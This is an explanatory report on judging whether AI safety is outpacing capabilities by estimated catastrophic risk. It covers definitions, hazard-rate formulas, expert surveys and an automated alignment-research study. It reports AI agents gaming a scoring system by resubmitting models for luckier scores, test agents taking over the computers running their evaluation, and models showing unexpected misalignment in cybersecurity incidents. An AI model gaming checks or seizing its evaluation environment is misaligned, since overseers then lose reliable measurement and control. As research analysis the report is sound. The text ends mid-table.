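# Estimated catastrophic risk as the measure of whether AI safety is gaining on AI capabilities

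## Differential progress and what a risk estimate is

Differential progress means advancing the work that protects people from a dangerous technology faster than the work that makes it more dangerous. In artificial intelligence (AI), the protective work is called AI safety. It covers research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, computer security and regulation. Capabilities work enables systems to do more, such as write better software, plan further ahead and act with less supervision. Most of this work has ordinary commercial uses, but some of it also increases the danger, because a system that writes better software can also write better malware.

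People who want AI safety to gain on AI capabilities can still disagree about how to tell whether that is happening. One obvious measure is the number of safety papers. A rival view holds that safety is gaining only if the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe falls while AI systems grow more capable, however many papers are published. That probability concerns an event that has never happened and that people define in incompatible ways.

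### Where the idea comes from

The term goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered in *Existential Risks* how to deal with technologies that might wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. He expected bans to fail in the cases that mattered most. Somebody will probably build any feasible technology with a large market, and for something like self-replicating nanomachines, a single breach of the ban could be fatal to humanity. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and so perhaps their order. Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this policy differential technological development. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered developments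 that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, with some exceptions.

Nielsen (2024) remarks that the practice is older than the term. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who taught besieged cities how to defend themselves in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. Sandberg also reviewed past technology bans and found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, few people want it and one authority decides. They tend to fail when it is cheap to develop out of sight and many parties have strong reasons to want it. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective. AI seems to meet some of the conditions for both success and failure, since training the largest systems takes enormous data centres, but many companies and states want the result.

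Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for the people who fund and regulate research. Their model is climate policy, where governments pushed low-emission technology ahead instead of relying only on limits to the dirty kind. They distinguish three sorts of technology worth advancing:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. In AI, a training method that makes a model less prone to deceive its users would count.
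- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and protect against its effects, as better software patching protects against AI-written cyberattacks.
- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits at lower risk, for example a narrow system for designing proteins in place of a general-purpose agent.

All this presupposes that someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", which is a modest claim. (The peer-reviewed version, by Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps the argument and changes the name.)

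"Differential progress" is the wider term. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines it as putting risk-reducing developments of any kind ahead of risk-increasing ones, so a treaty or a change in political attitudes can count as well as an invention. "Progress" here includes lasting changes for the worse. The post also notes that it is often unclear in advance which developments are dangerous.

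Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, shows why that last point matters. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies especially worth promoting, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and, once it existed, it could help against other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying it tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and tends to raise the total if it is relatively low. Using figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the paper puts the risk this century at 10% for AI and about 8% for the other hazardous new technologies together. Those figures are close enough that a small revision to either could change the advice. Calling work "risk-reducing" therefore already requires some estimate of risk.

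### Effort, output and outcome

"Differential progress" can mean either the act of prioritizing protective work or the result, that protective work has pulled ahead. The two require different measurements, as an example from road safety shows.

A transport ministry can measure its effort on road safety by how much it spends and how many traffic police it employs. It can measure its output by how many kilometres of crash barrier it puts up and how many studies of braking distance it publishes. Or it can measure the outcome, road deaths, which the spending and the barriers are meant to reduce. These measures often move together, but they don't have to. A ministry might double its budget and its barriers and deaths might still rise, because it put the barriers where few people crash, or because drivers bought faster cars in the same years.

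For AI safety, effort is money, researchers and the computing power that companies set aside for safety work. Output is papers, tests and monitoring tools. The outcome is whether a catastrophe happens. Road deaths happen every week and a ministry can count them, but there have been no existential catastrophes from AI. The count would still be zero the day before the first one, whether the danger had been shrinking or growing. Bostrom made the general point in 2002 that we can't learn from errors with existential risks. Any outcome measure therefore has to use a probability instead of a count.

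Counting researchers or papers does not show how much their work lowers the probability of catastrophe. McAleese needed that rate to estimate the benefit of a year of delay, so he guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take roughly 50 years. He called these estimates very uncertain and listed reasons why the rate might change. Researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down. Progress may also speed up if there are more researchers, or if their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the ones that matter.

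### What the probability of a one-off event means

When a ministry says that a driver has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying on the road this year, it is reporting a frequency, the number of deaths divided by the number of drivers. Nobody can calculate such a frequency for an AI catastrophe. Some statisticians use the word "probability" only for frequencies, and in their usage the probability of an AI catastrophe does not exist.

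People who estimate AI risk use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, or how confident a person is given what they know. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% is as confident that it will happen as they would be of blindly drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Bostrom likewise defines probability as "the best current subjective estimate" of the adverse outcome.

Bostrom's example is the first test of an atomic bomb. At the time there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the outcome had some probability given what was understood then, and people can only decide on the understanding they have. This seems right as an account of decisions. It works less well for tracking danger over time, because settling the question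 changed what physicists believed but not whether the atmosphere could ignite.

A degree of belief can be well or badly supported. One check is whether it is consistent with the person's other beliefs. Someone who gives extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100 has made a mistake, since the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2050. Another check is the person's record on other questions. Of all the events to which a good forecaster gave 10%, about one in ten should have happened. A third is how the number responds to evidence. Suppose one person has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen heads in half of the tosses, while another knows only that the coin may be bent. Both may say 50% for the next toss, but five heads in a row should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's. Estimates of AI catastrophe are much more like the second person's,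 as McAleese concedes when he writes that humanity has no experience of superintelligence and so has little evidence to draw on.

A government that permits an AI system acts as if the risk is low enough, so it makes a judgement about the risk even if it declines to give a number. Stating a probability at least lets other people see how low it thought the risk was.

### What a complete estimate has to state

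A bare "10%" says almost nothing. Ord's figure, as McAleese reports it, is a good example of a complete one, because a reader can fill in every part:

- the event, an existential catastrophe that unaligned AI causes;
- the horizon, meaning the date by which the event must happen to count, here the end of the 21st century;
- the assumptions, chiefly that humanity will put significant effort into reducing the risk;
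- the person estimating, here Ord alone and not a panel;
- the date of the estimate, 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

People quoting a risk estimate leave out its assumptions more often than any other part. McAleese thinks the risk would be far above 10% with no effort at alignment, and his own 50% estimate is for a different scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2022 with little safety work done. A reader who saw only "10% (2020)" and "50% (2022)" might conclude that the risk had quintupled in two years.

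Risk estimates are also hard to compare when they don't state a time horizon. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and about 53% over seventy-five. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided", in a sentence that gives no date. His figure also covers every source of existential disaster, from nanotechnology to asteroids, so comparing it with Ord's 10% for AI doesn't show whether risk fell between 2002 and 2020.

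### Why figures for different catastrophes do not join up

"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Some survey questions ask about human extinction or humanity's permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. Another definition requires that at least 10% of all people die within five years, which is more than 800 million deaths at today's population. A third requires only one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

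| Invented case | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% of people dead within five years | One million deaths or $100 billion in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take permanent control and nobody dies | Yes | No | Depends on how one prices the loss |
| An AI-designed virus kills 900 million people in two years and society recovers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same virus kills 900 million people evenly over ten years | No | No | Yes |
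| An AI-run attack on payment systems costs $300 billion and nobody dies | No | No | Yes |

An outcome that meets a more extreme definition does not always meet the milder ones. Extinction within five years would satisfy all three definitions, but a bloodless takeover satisfies the most extreme one and fails the middle one. So a probability under one definition is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the probability under another.

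*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a figure of about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment can qualify. It calls such harms "catastrophic" only if humanity can eventually recover, and classes anything worse as "existential". Its "catastrophic" category therefore excludes extinction, which a definition by deaths would include.

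A series of risk estimates can show a trend only if every estimate refers to the same event. A forecaster might always give extinction or disempowerment a 3% chance, the death of a tenth of humanity 8%, and the million-death or $100 billion event 25%, all by the same end date. If one study asked her the first question in 2023, another asked the second in 2024, and a third asked the last in 2025, a plot of her answers would show the risk of "AI catastrophe" rising eightfold, even though she never changed her mind. Reversing the order of the studies would produce an equally large fall.

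### Median and mean

Most published figures summarise the answers of many people, and the choice of summary can matter as much as the definition. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean, or average, is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers.

Suppose nine people give the probability of some catastrophe as 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the mean is almost 20%, higher than seven of the nine answers. Because probabilities can't be negative, no answer can be more than five points below the median, while the answer of someone who thinks the catastrophe is nearly certain can be more than 90 points above it. Whenever most answers are low and a few are very high, the mean is well above the median.

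The mean and median also respond to different changes in the answers. If the most worried person drops from 90% to 45%, the mean falls by five points and the median does not move. If both people at 5% drop to 3%, the median falls to 3%, a cut of two-fifths, while the mean falls by less than half a point. Neither summary is the correct one. The median describes the typical respondent and is barely affected by extreme answers. A reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should adopt the mean, because it allows for the possibility that the person at 90% knows something.

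McAleese's 2022 summary of the evidence lists three estimates in one column. The first, 18%, is the average from a survey of experts on the chance that human-level machine intelligence, if built, would cause an existential catastrophe. The second, 5%, is the median from a different survey, which asked about an "extremely bad outcome". The third, 10%, is Ord's personal estimate for this century. The column is a rough sign that several informed people took the danger seriously, but it would be useless for measuring whether the danger was rising or falling, because the question and the method of summary differ from one estimate to the next.

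## The case for judging progress by risk instead of research activity

The argument for judging AI safety by the estimated probability of catastrophe has four premises:

1. People value safety research because it lowers the chance of catastrophe.
2. Research activity can grow while that chance stays the same or rises.
3. A risk estimate takes in things that counts of research leave out, such as whether companies adopt the results, how hard they compete, how well they secure their systems and what governments require.
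4. People can estimate the risk well enough to guide choices.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should use the risk estimate to judge whether safety is gaining on capabilities, and should treat papers, researchers and budgets as ways to lower the risk. Published work supports several of the premises separately, but the full argument is this report's reconstruction, including the conclusion that the estimate should be the main measure of progress.

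### The closest view in print

The nearest thing to a published version comes from Joe Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though he states in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that he speaks only for himself. He separates how hard the alignment problem turns out to be, which nobody controls, from how competently civilization responds to it. The overall probability of failure then combines the two across every level of difficulty:

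P(failure) = Σ P(difficulty) × P(failure given that difficulty)

The number of papers a line of research produces can be a poor guide to how much it reduces risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of being easy, 30% of being moderately hard and 20% of being very hard, and that the chance of failure in those cases is 5%, 30% and 80%. The total chance of failure is then 27.5%. Research that cuts the chance of failure in the easy case from 5% to 1% lowers the total by two percentage points, while research that cuts it in the very hard case from 80% to 60% lowers the total by four. The work on the easy case might still produce far more papers, because easy problems give results sooner.

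Carlsmith also offers a simpler picture, in which the aim is to keep a developer's "capability frontier" (the most powerful AI it has built or deployed) within its "safety range" (the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely). In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he adds that AI systems will increasingly do the work on both sides. Capable systems help to build more capable ones, and systems that people can use safely help to extend the safety range, evaluate risk and restrain development. To keep the frontier within the range, the safety work has to outpace the capabilities work or hold it back.

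This is close to the outcome view, because research counts for little unless it extends the range or improves restraint. But Carlsmith's test is whether the frontier is inside the range. He thinks the ability to track and forecast risk is worth improving, though he doesn't propose grading the field by whether a stated probability falls from year to year.

John Wentworth, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, objected that every company has its own frontier and its own range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned this complication but left it out of the model for simplicity. The objection supports using a probability, because the safety margins of a dozen companies are hard to add up, while a single probability of catastrophe covers all of them.

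### What safety research is for

At least one organisation defines AI existential safety research by the outcome it is meant to affect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes research into the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and into which types of research could minimize that risk.

The premise that people value safety research because it reduces catastrophic risk is too broad. Much of what companies call safety work deals with biased answers, invented facts or leaks of personal information. A method that stops a chatbot from revealing medical records is worth having even if it does nothing to prevent extinction, and it would be unfair to call it a failure for that reason. The premise is true of research that people fund or defend because of catastrophic risk, and differential progress is mainly about that research.

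Even there, the definition refers to research that *could* minimize the risk. A project can meet it and lower nothing.

### How research can grow while the risk does not fall

Safety research can grow without reducing risk, most simply because nobody uses the results. A method lowers total risk only to the extent that it addresses a real part of the danger, works, and is used where the danger is. Suppose a monitoring technique addresses 30% of the risk, prevents half of the failures in that part, and is used by developers responsible for a fifth of that part. It removes 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%, of the total, so a risk of 10% becomes 9.7%. Ten more papers refining the technique may barely change that figure if they don't change who uses it. Competition makes adoption harder. According to Grey and Segerie, developers under pressure to be first put speed ahead of careful testing, and safety becomes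 a competitive disadvantage.

Safety results can also make AI more capable. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) concerns reward modelling, in which a system learns from human feedback what people want so that developers can train other systems to do it. The paper was meant to improve safety, in the hope that this work would help with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. It also acknowledges that better reward models could make general systems more capable and hasten existential risk. The effect on total risk depends on which contribution is larger, and a publication count doesn't measure that.

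Safety test scores can also overstate progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that if scores on a safety benchmark (a standard test) closely follow general capability, more capable models will probably score higher anyway, so researchers can report safety progress that would have happened without their work. The paper adds that higher scores don't necessarily mean lower overall risk, since the more capable model may also be able to do more harm.

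Developers may also respond to a safety gain by going faster, much as a driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presented ways of reading and adjusting what happens inside a language model. Its disclosure about side effects said that people might worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, and that companies or countries might race harder as a result. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while they can see an unsolved problem with it. Solving the visible problem therefore brings deployment forward, while the problems that leaders can't see remain. On this argument, work on visible problems could have low or even negative value.

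Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back when they see a problem. If they would have deployed anyway, solving it is purely a gain. Neither Dai nor *Representation Engineering* measured how much faster anyone moved, so the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

Finally, capabilities can grow faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if developers replace AI systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each level of system for safety work. If safety researchers also doubled their monthly output, they would do no more research per level of capability than before, and they would fall behind if each level brought harder problems.

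### Automated research as the hard case

AI systems that do alignment research greatly widen the gap between how much research is done and how much it reduces risk. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) starts from the question of how alignment can keep up when AI models already help to develop their successors. Anthropic also reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

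In August came a broader experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, mostly in small open models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
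| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
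| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum and a leaderboard. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submit the code to a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

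The score measured how much of the gap between the model's initial result and 100% the method closed. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% on a test closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so an agent could not succeed by mastering a single test.

It worked on all ten failures, and by Anthropic's account the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison.

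The comparison between the agents and human researchers was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the highest of many noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards.

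The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a paper that had an abstract, a motivation and at least five references. They cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. The number of papers greatly overstates the number of ideas, since 98% of the proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Anyone measuring safety progress by papers would still have to record an extraordinary year.

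The experiment gives good evidence that a method works on particular failures, but little evidence of how much of the catastrophic risk those failures account for or whether developers will adopt the fixes. Most of the trained models had between two and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the systems people worry about. In a more relevant test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full production training, reached 72%. This suggests automated research could reduce the effort alignment training takes, which might matter a great deal if time is short, but it doesn't show that the released model was any safer as a result.

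Chen and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that agents cannot improve a score for a failure nobody has learned to measure. Some serious failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time. Experiments on those failures are slow, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A month after the study, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, so one kind of behaviour can improve while tests miss a worse one.

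Both risk estimates and paper counts can miss errors in the research itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research done by AI agents could fail even without sabotage. Much of this research requires judgements that are hard to check, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, and developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. Research output would rise and the estimated risk would fall while the real danger stayed the same. The August study avoids much of this problem because it uses benchmarks instead of human opinion to decide whether a fix works, but this limits it to failures that people already know how to test for.

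### What an estimate can take in

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe can account for everything that affects whether the catastrophe happens. If a company publishes an excellent safety method and its main rival ignores it, the estimate should barely move. If thieves steal a dangerous model from a careless developer, the estimate should rise even though safety research has not changed. A treaty that slowed the race might lower the estimate more than years of papers would. Grey and Segerie write that competition and poor coordination amplify danger independently of any specific AI capability.

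An estimate of catastrophic risk reflects only what the person making it has considered. An engineer answering a survey may know a lot about training methods and little about export controls, but her number will look as comprehensive as anyone else's. A single probability also doesn't show why it changed, so a two-point fall could come from better alignment, a new law or a change of mood. A careful estimate with stated reasons therefore does include what counts of research activity leave out, but a bare number might not.

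### How accurate the estimate has to be

How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a government would pay for a safety programme if the risk were above 1%, and its advisers' estimates range from 3% to 20%. The government should pay even if the lowest estimate is right. But if it wants to know a year later whether the programme has lowered the risk by one percentage point, the same advisers' estimates would be nearly useless, because replacing two or three advisers could change the average by more than that.

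Risk estimates are much easier to defend as a reason to take the danger seriously than as a way to track progress, which is what the outcome view needs them for. Some critics reject even the easier use, as in the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Comparisons between risk estimates may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. A forecaster whose estimates are always double the true risk will still get the ratio between two situations right. This is one reason to ask the same people about the same danger under different assumptions.

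### Who gets the credit for a fall

Even a real and well-measured fall in risk would not show that research had caused it. A new law, better computer security and a commercial slump that slowed development might all have contributed in the same year. The largest recent survey of experts on how much protective measures matter shows that they are far from able to separate these causes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers in later rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They were given a list of 24 risks from MIT's AI Risk Repository and rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each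 risk.

For every risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue existing practices without adding protections specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Neither scenario is quite a forecast, because someone who expected a few new protections but not many would put the actual risk somewhere between the two.

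| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

On the panel's average estimates, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10% and none fell below 5%. The risks overlap, so their probabilities shouldn't be added together. The experts chose to take part in a study of AI risk and rated risks in their own specialities, and both factors may have raised the estimates.

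The panel evidently believed that protective measures could remove a large part of the danger. But the difference between the columns may not measure the value of safety work. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the estimates for the biggest risks fell furthest: experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, they may have had in mind measures already under way, or the larger estimates may have had more room to fall. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. Saeri and colleagues also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another better filters, and they did not ask which measures would work.

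The estimated risk from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, a larger proportion than for any other risk in the table. A new alignment method would not by itself stop companies from racing each other, so the experts presumably had rules or agreements in mind. If they were right, a count of technical safety research would leave out some of the most effective protection against catastrophe.

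The best reply to the attribution objection is that knowing whether the danger has fallen is useful even before anyone knows why. But a funder choosing between two research programmes needs to know why, and an estimate of total risk doesn't show that. A better version of the Delphi question would name one measure, such as mandatory security standards for AI developers, and ask the same experts to estimate the risk with and without it. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study of how well particular mitigations work. Such estimates would still be expert opinion, so they would need support from experiments and from results where governments adopt the measure.

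### When the estimate becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to push it in one direction. If regulators let companies release more powerful systems whenever the estimated risk is low enough, companies will want low estimates, and they can get them without lying. Suppose five honest panels put a risk at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. A company could commission all five and publish only the 6% estimate, which is less than half the highest, without making anybody safer. It could also choose a shorter horizon, a more extreme definition of catastrophe or a panel of optimists. Organisations that raise money by warning of disaster have an incentive to seek high estimates.

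The automated researchers in Anthropic's study did something very similar. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Repeated testing can cause trouble even without cheating. According to an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, a developer who relies on the same tests many times undermines them, because doing so selects partly for models whose faults the tests miss.

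Defenders of judging progress by risk can answer that measures of research activity are even easier to inflate. Anyone rewarded for safety papers can now have AI agents write them for a few dollars each. To protect a risk estimate from manipulation, an independent body could fix the definition of catastrophe and the time horizon in advance, choose the panel of forecasters, and publish every answer with its reasons. Forecasters should never earn more for giving a lower estimate.

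These protections help, but catastrophe estimates can't be checked against a hidden test the way benchmark results can. Chen and colleagues could hide a test from their agents and use it later to find out whether an improvement was real. The more weight a government puts on a catastrophe estimate, the more it has to rely on the honesty of the process that produced it.

### What to steer by from month to month

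A research manager can't wait for the estimated risk to change. Next month she has to decide whether to continue an experiment, hire two engineers or move computing power between projects. Effort and output respond to her decisions within weeks, but the risk of catastrophe may not respond measurably at all, and if it does, she will probably find out long afterwards. The automated researchers improved so quickly because they got quick feedback, in the form of a score after about 30 minutes of training.

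This objection is a good reason not to manage research by risk estimates, but the manager still needs a way to choose the faster measures. She could track the share of known attacks that a monitoring system catches, the number of developers using it, or the quality of a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). Each is worth tracking only if she has reason to believe that improving it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and she should be able to state that reason clearly enough for someone else to challenge it.

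A transport ministry can use yearly road deaths to judge whether its crash barriers are working, and change its plans if deaths don't fall. To do the same, AI safety researchers would need a yearly risk estimate accurate enough to show whether five years of apparent progress had made any difference.

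## Which probability should fall as capabilities rise

A yearly estimate of AI risk could be any of at least four numbers. One can rise in the same year that another falls, so anyone judging progress by risk has to choose one.

| Quantity | Example of the question |
|---|---|
| Total risk by a fixed date | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? |
| Hazard rate | If AI has not caused extinction before 2030, how likely is it to do so during 2030? |
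| Capability-conditional risk | If a company built superintelligence this year, how likely would it be to cause extinction? |
| Risk from systems deployed today | How likely are the AI systems now in use to cause extinction? |

People usually use "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of disaster, to mean total risk by a fixed date. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the term typically refers to extinction within the 21st century. They write p(doom|TAI) for a capability-conditional risk, the probability of extinction after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing extinction once it does, p(doom) is about 8%, provided that extinction follows quickly and other causes add little. Growiec and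 Prettner also consider cases in which AI takes control and people die out later, perhaps because the system gains a new ability. A takeover in 2095 followed by extinction in 2110 would count towards p(doom|TAI) but not towards p(doom).

Life insurers use hazard rates, such as the chance that an 80-year-old dies within the year. That chance is a hazard rate because it applies only to people who have lived to 80.

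The risk from deployed systems leaves out systems that a company has built but not released, though it sounds like the simplest of the four. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, and argue that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. A question about "systems that exist today" would include those agents, even though they were not a product on sale.

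### From a hazard rate to a total

Anyone who knows the hazard rate for every year up to some date can work out the total risk by that date:

P(by T) = 1 − exp(−∫h dt)

- P(by T) is the probability that the catastrophe happens between now and the date T.
- h is the hazard rate, which may change from year to year.
- ∫h dt is the sum of the hazard over the whole period from now to T, or the area under a graph of h.
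- exp(−∫h dt) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power of minus that sum. It gives the probability of getting through the whole period safely, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of not getting through.

Each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened, so adding up the yearly risks overstates the total. At 1% a year for a hundred years, the yearly risks add up to 100%, but the formula gives a total risk of 63%.

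The formula shows that questions with a fixed date can mislead, because the total risk falls as the date approaches even if the annual hazard stays constant. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year. In 2026, with 74 years left until 2100, the total risk is about 7.1%. In 2036, with 64 years left, it is 6.2%, about an eighth lower. By 2090 it is 1%. A forecaster who still said 7.1% in 2036 would be implying, perhaps without noticing, that the annual hazard had risen by about 16%.

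One way around this is to always estimate the risk over the next ten years. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, that estimate stays at about 1%. But the estimate can also change just because a dangerous event has come within the ten-year window. If all the danger comes from a single event that everyone expects in 2040, the ten-year risk is zero in 2029 and at its full level in 2031.

It would be better to ask about several dates and work out the hazard for each period in between. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, did this with forecasts of engineered pandemics from a tournament held in 2022. The participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They gave the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts'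 median answer was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%, 1.5% and 4%. A rough calculation with the formula above gives these yearly hazards:

| Period | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The experts' total keeps rising with the date, as it must, yet the yearly risk it implies after 2050 is about a seventh of the risk in the two decades before. Nobody would see that from the figure for 2100 alone. (The calculation treats each group's medians as if they were one person's answers, so it is only approximate.)

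### A high risk this decade and a low risk today

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express adds that Hubinger was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and later said the risk from current models remained low.

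The two statements are compatible because the first gives the total risk over ten years, most of it from systems that nobody has built yet, while the second is about systems in use now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 0.01% a year for the next three years and 1.5% a year for the seven after that, once far more capable systems exist. The formula then gives a ten-year risk of 10%, which is a thousand times the risk in the first year.

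Axios compared the warning to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is good and shows why both statements can be true, since a passenger who believed the warning could sensibly stay on the plane while demanding that Boeing stop work on the next one.

Of these two figures, the risk from today's systems is much easier to investigate, because testers can examine existing systems. But it gives poor warning of future danger. In the example, it stays at 0.01% for three years as the dangerous period approaches, and rises only once that period has begun.

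Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". It gave no date for the other three estimates, so nobody can convert them into hazard rates.

### Splitting a change in total risk

Total risk depends both on how capable AI becomes and on how dangerous it is at each level of capability. A simple model has two futures, one in which AI progress is slow and one in which it is rapid:

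total risk = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

Suppose a forecaster gives these numbers now and revises them a few years later:

| | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 30% | 60% |
| Risk if progress is slow | 1% | 1% |
| Risk if progress is rapid | 10% | 7% |
| Total risk | 3.7% | 4.6% |

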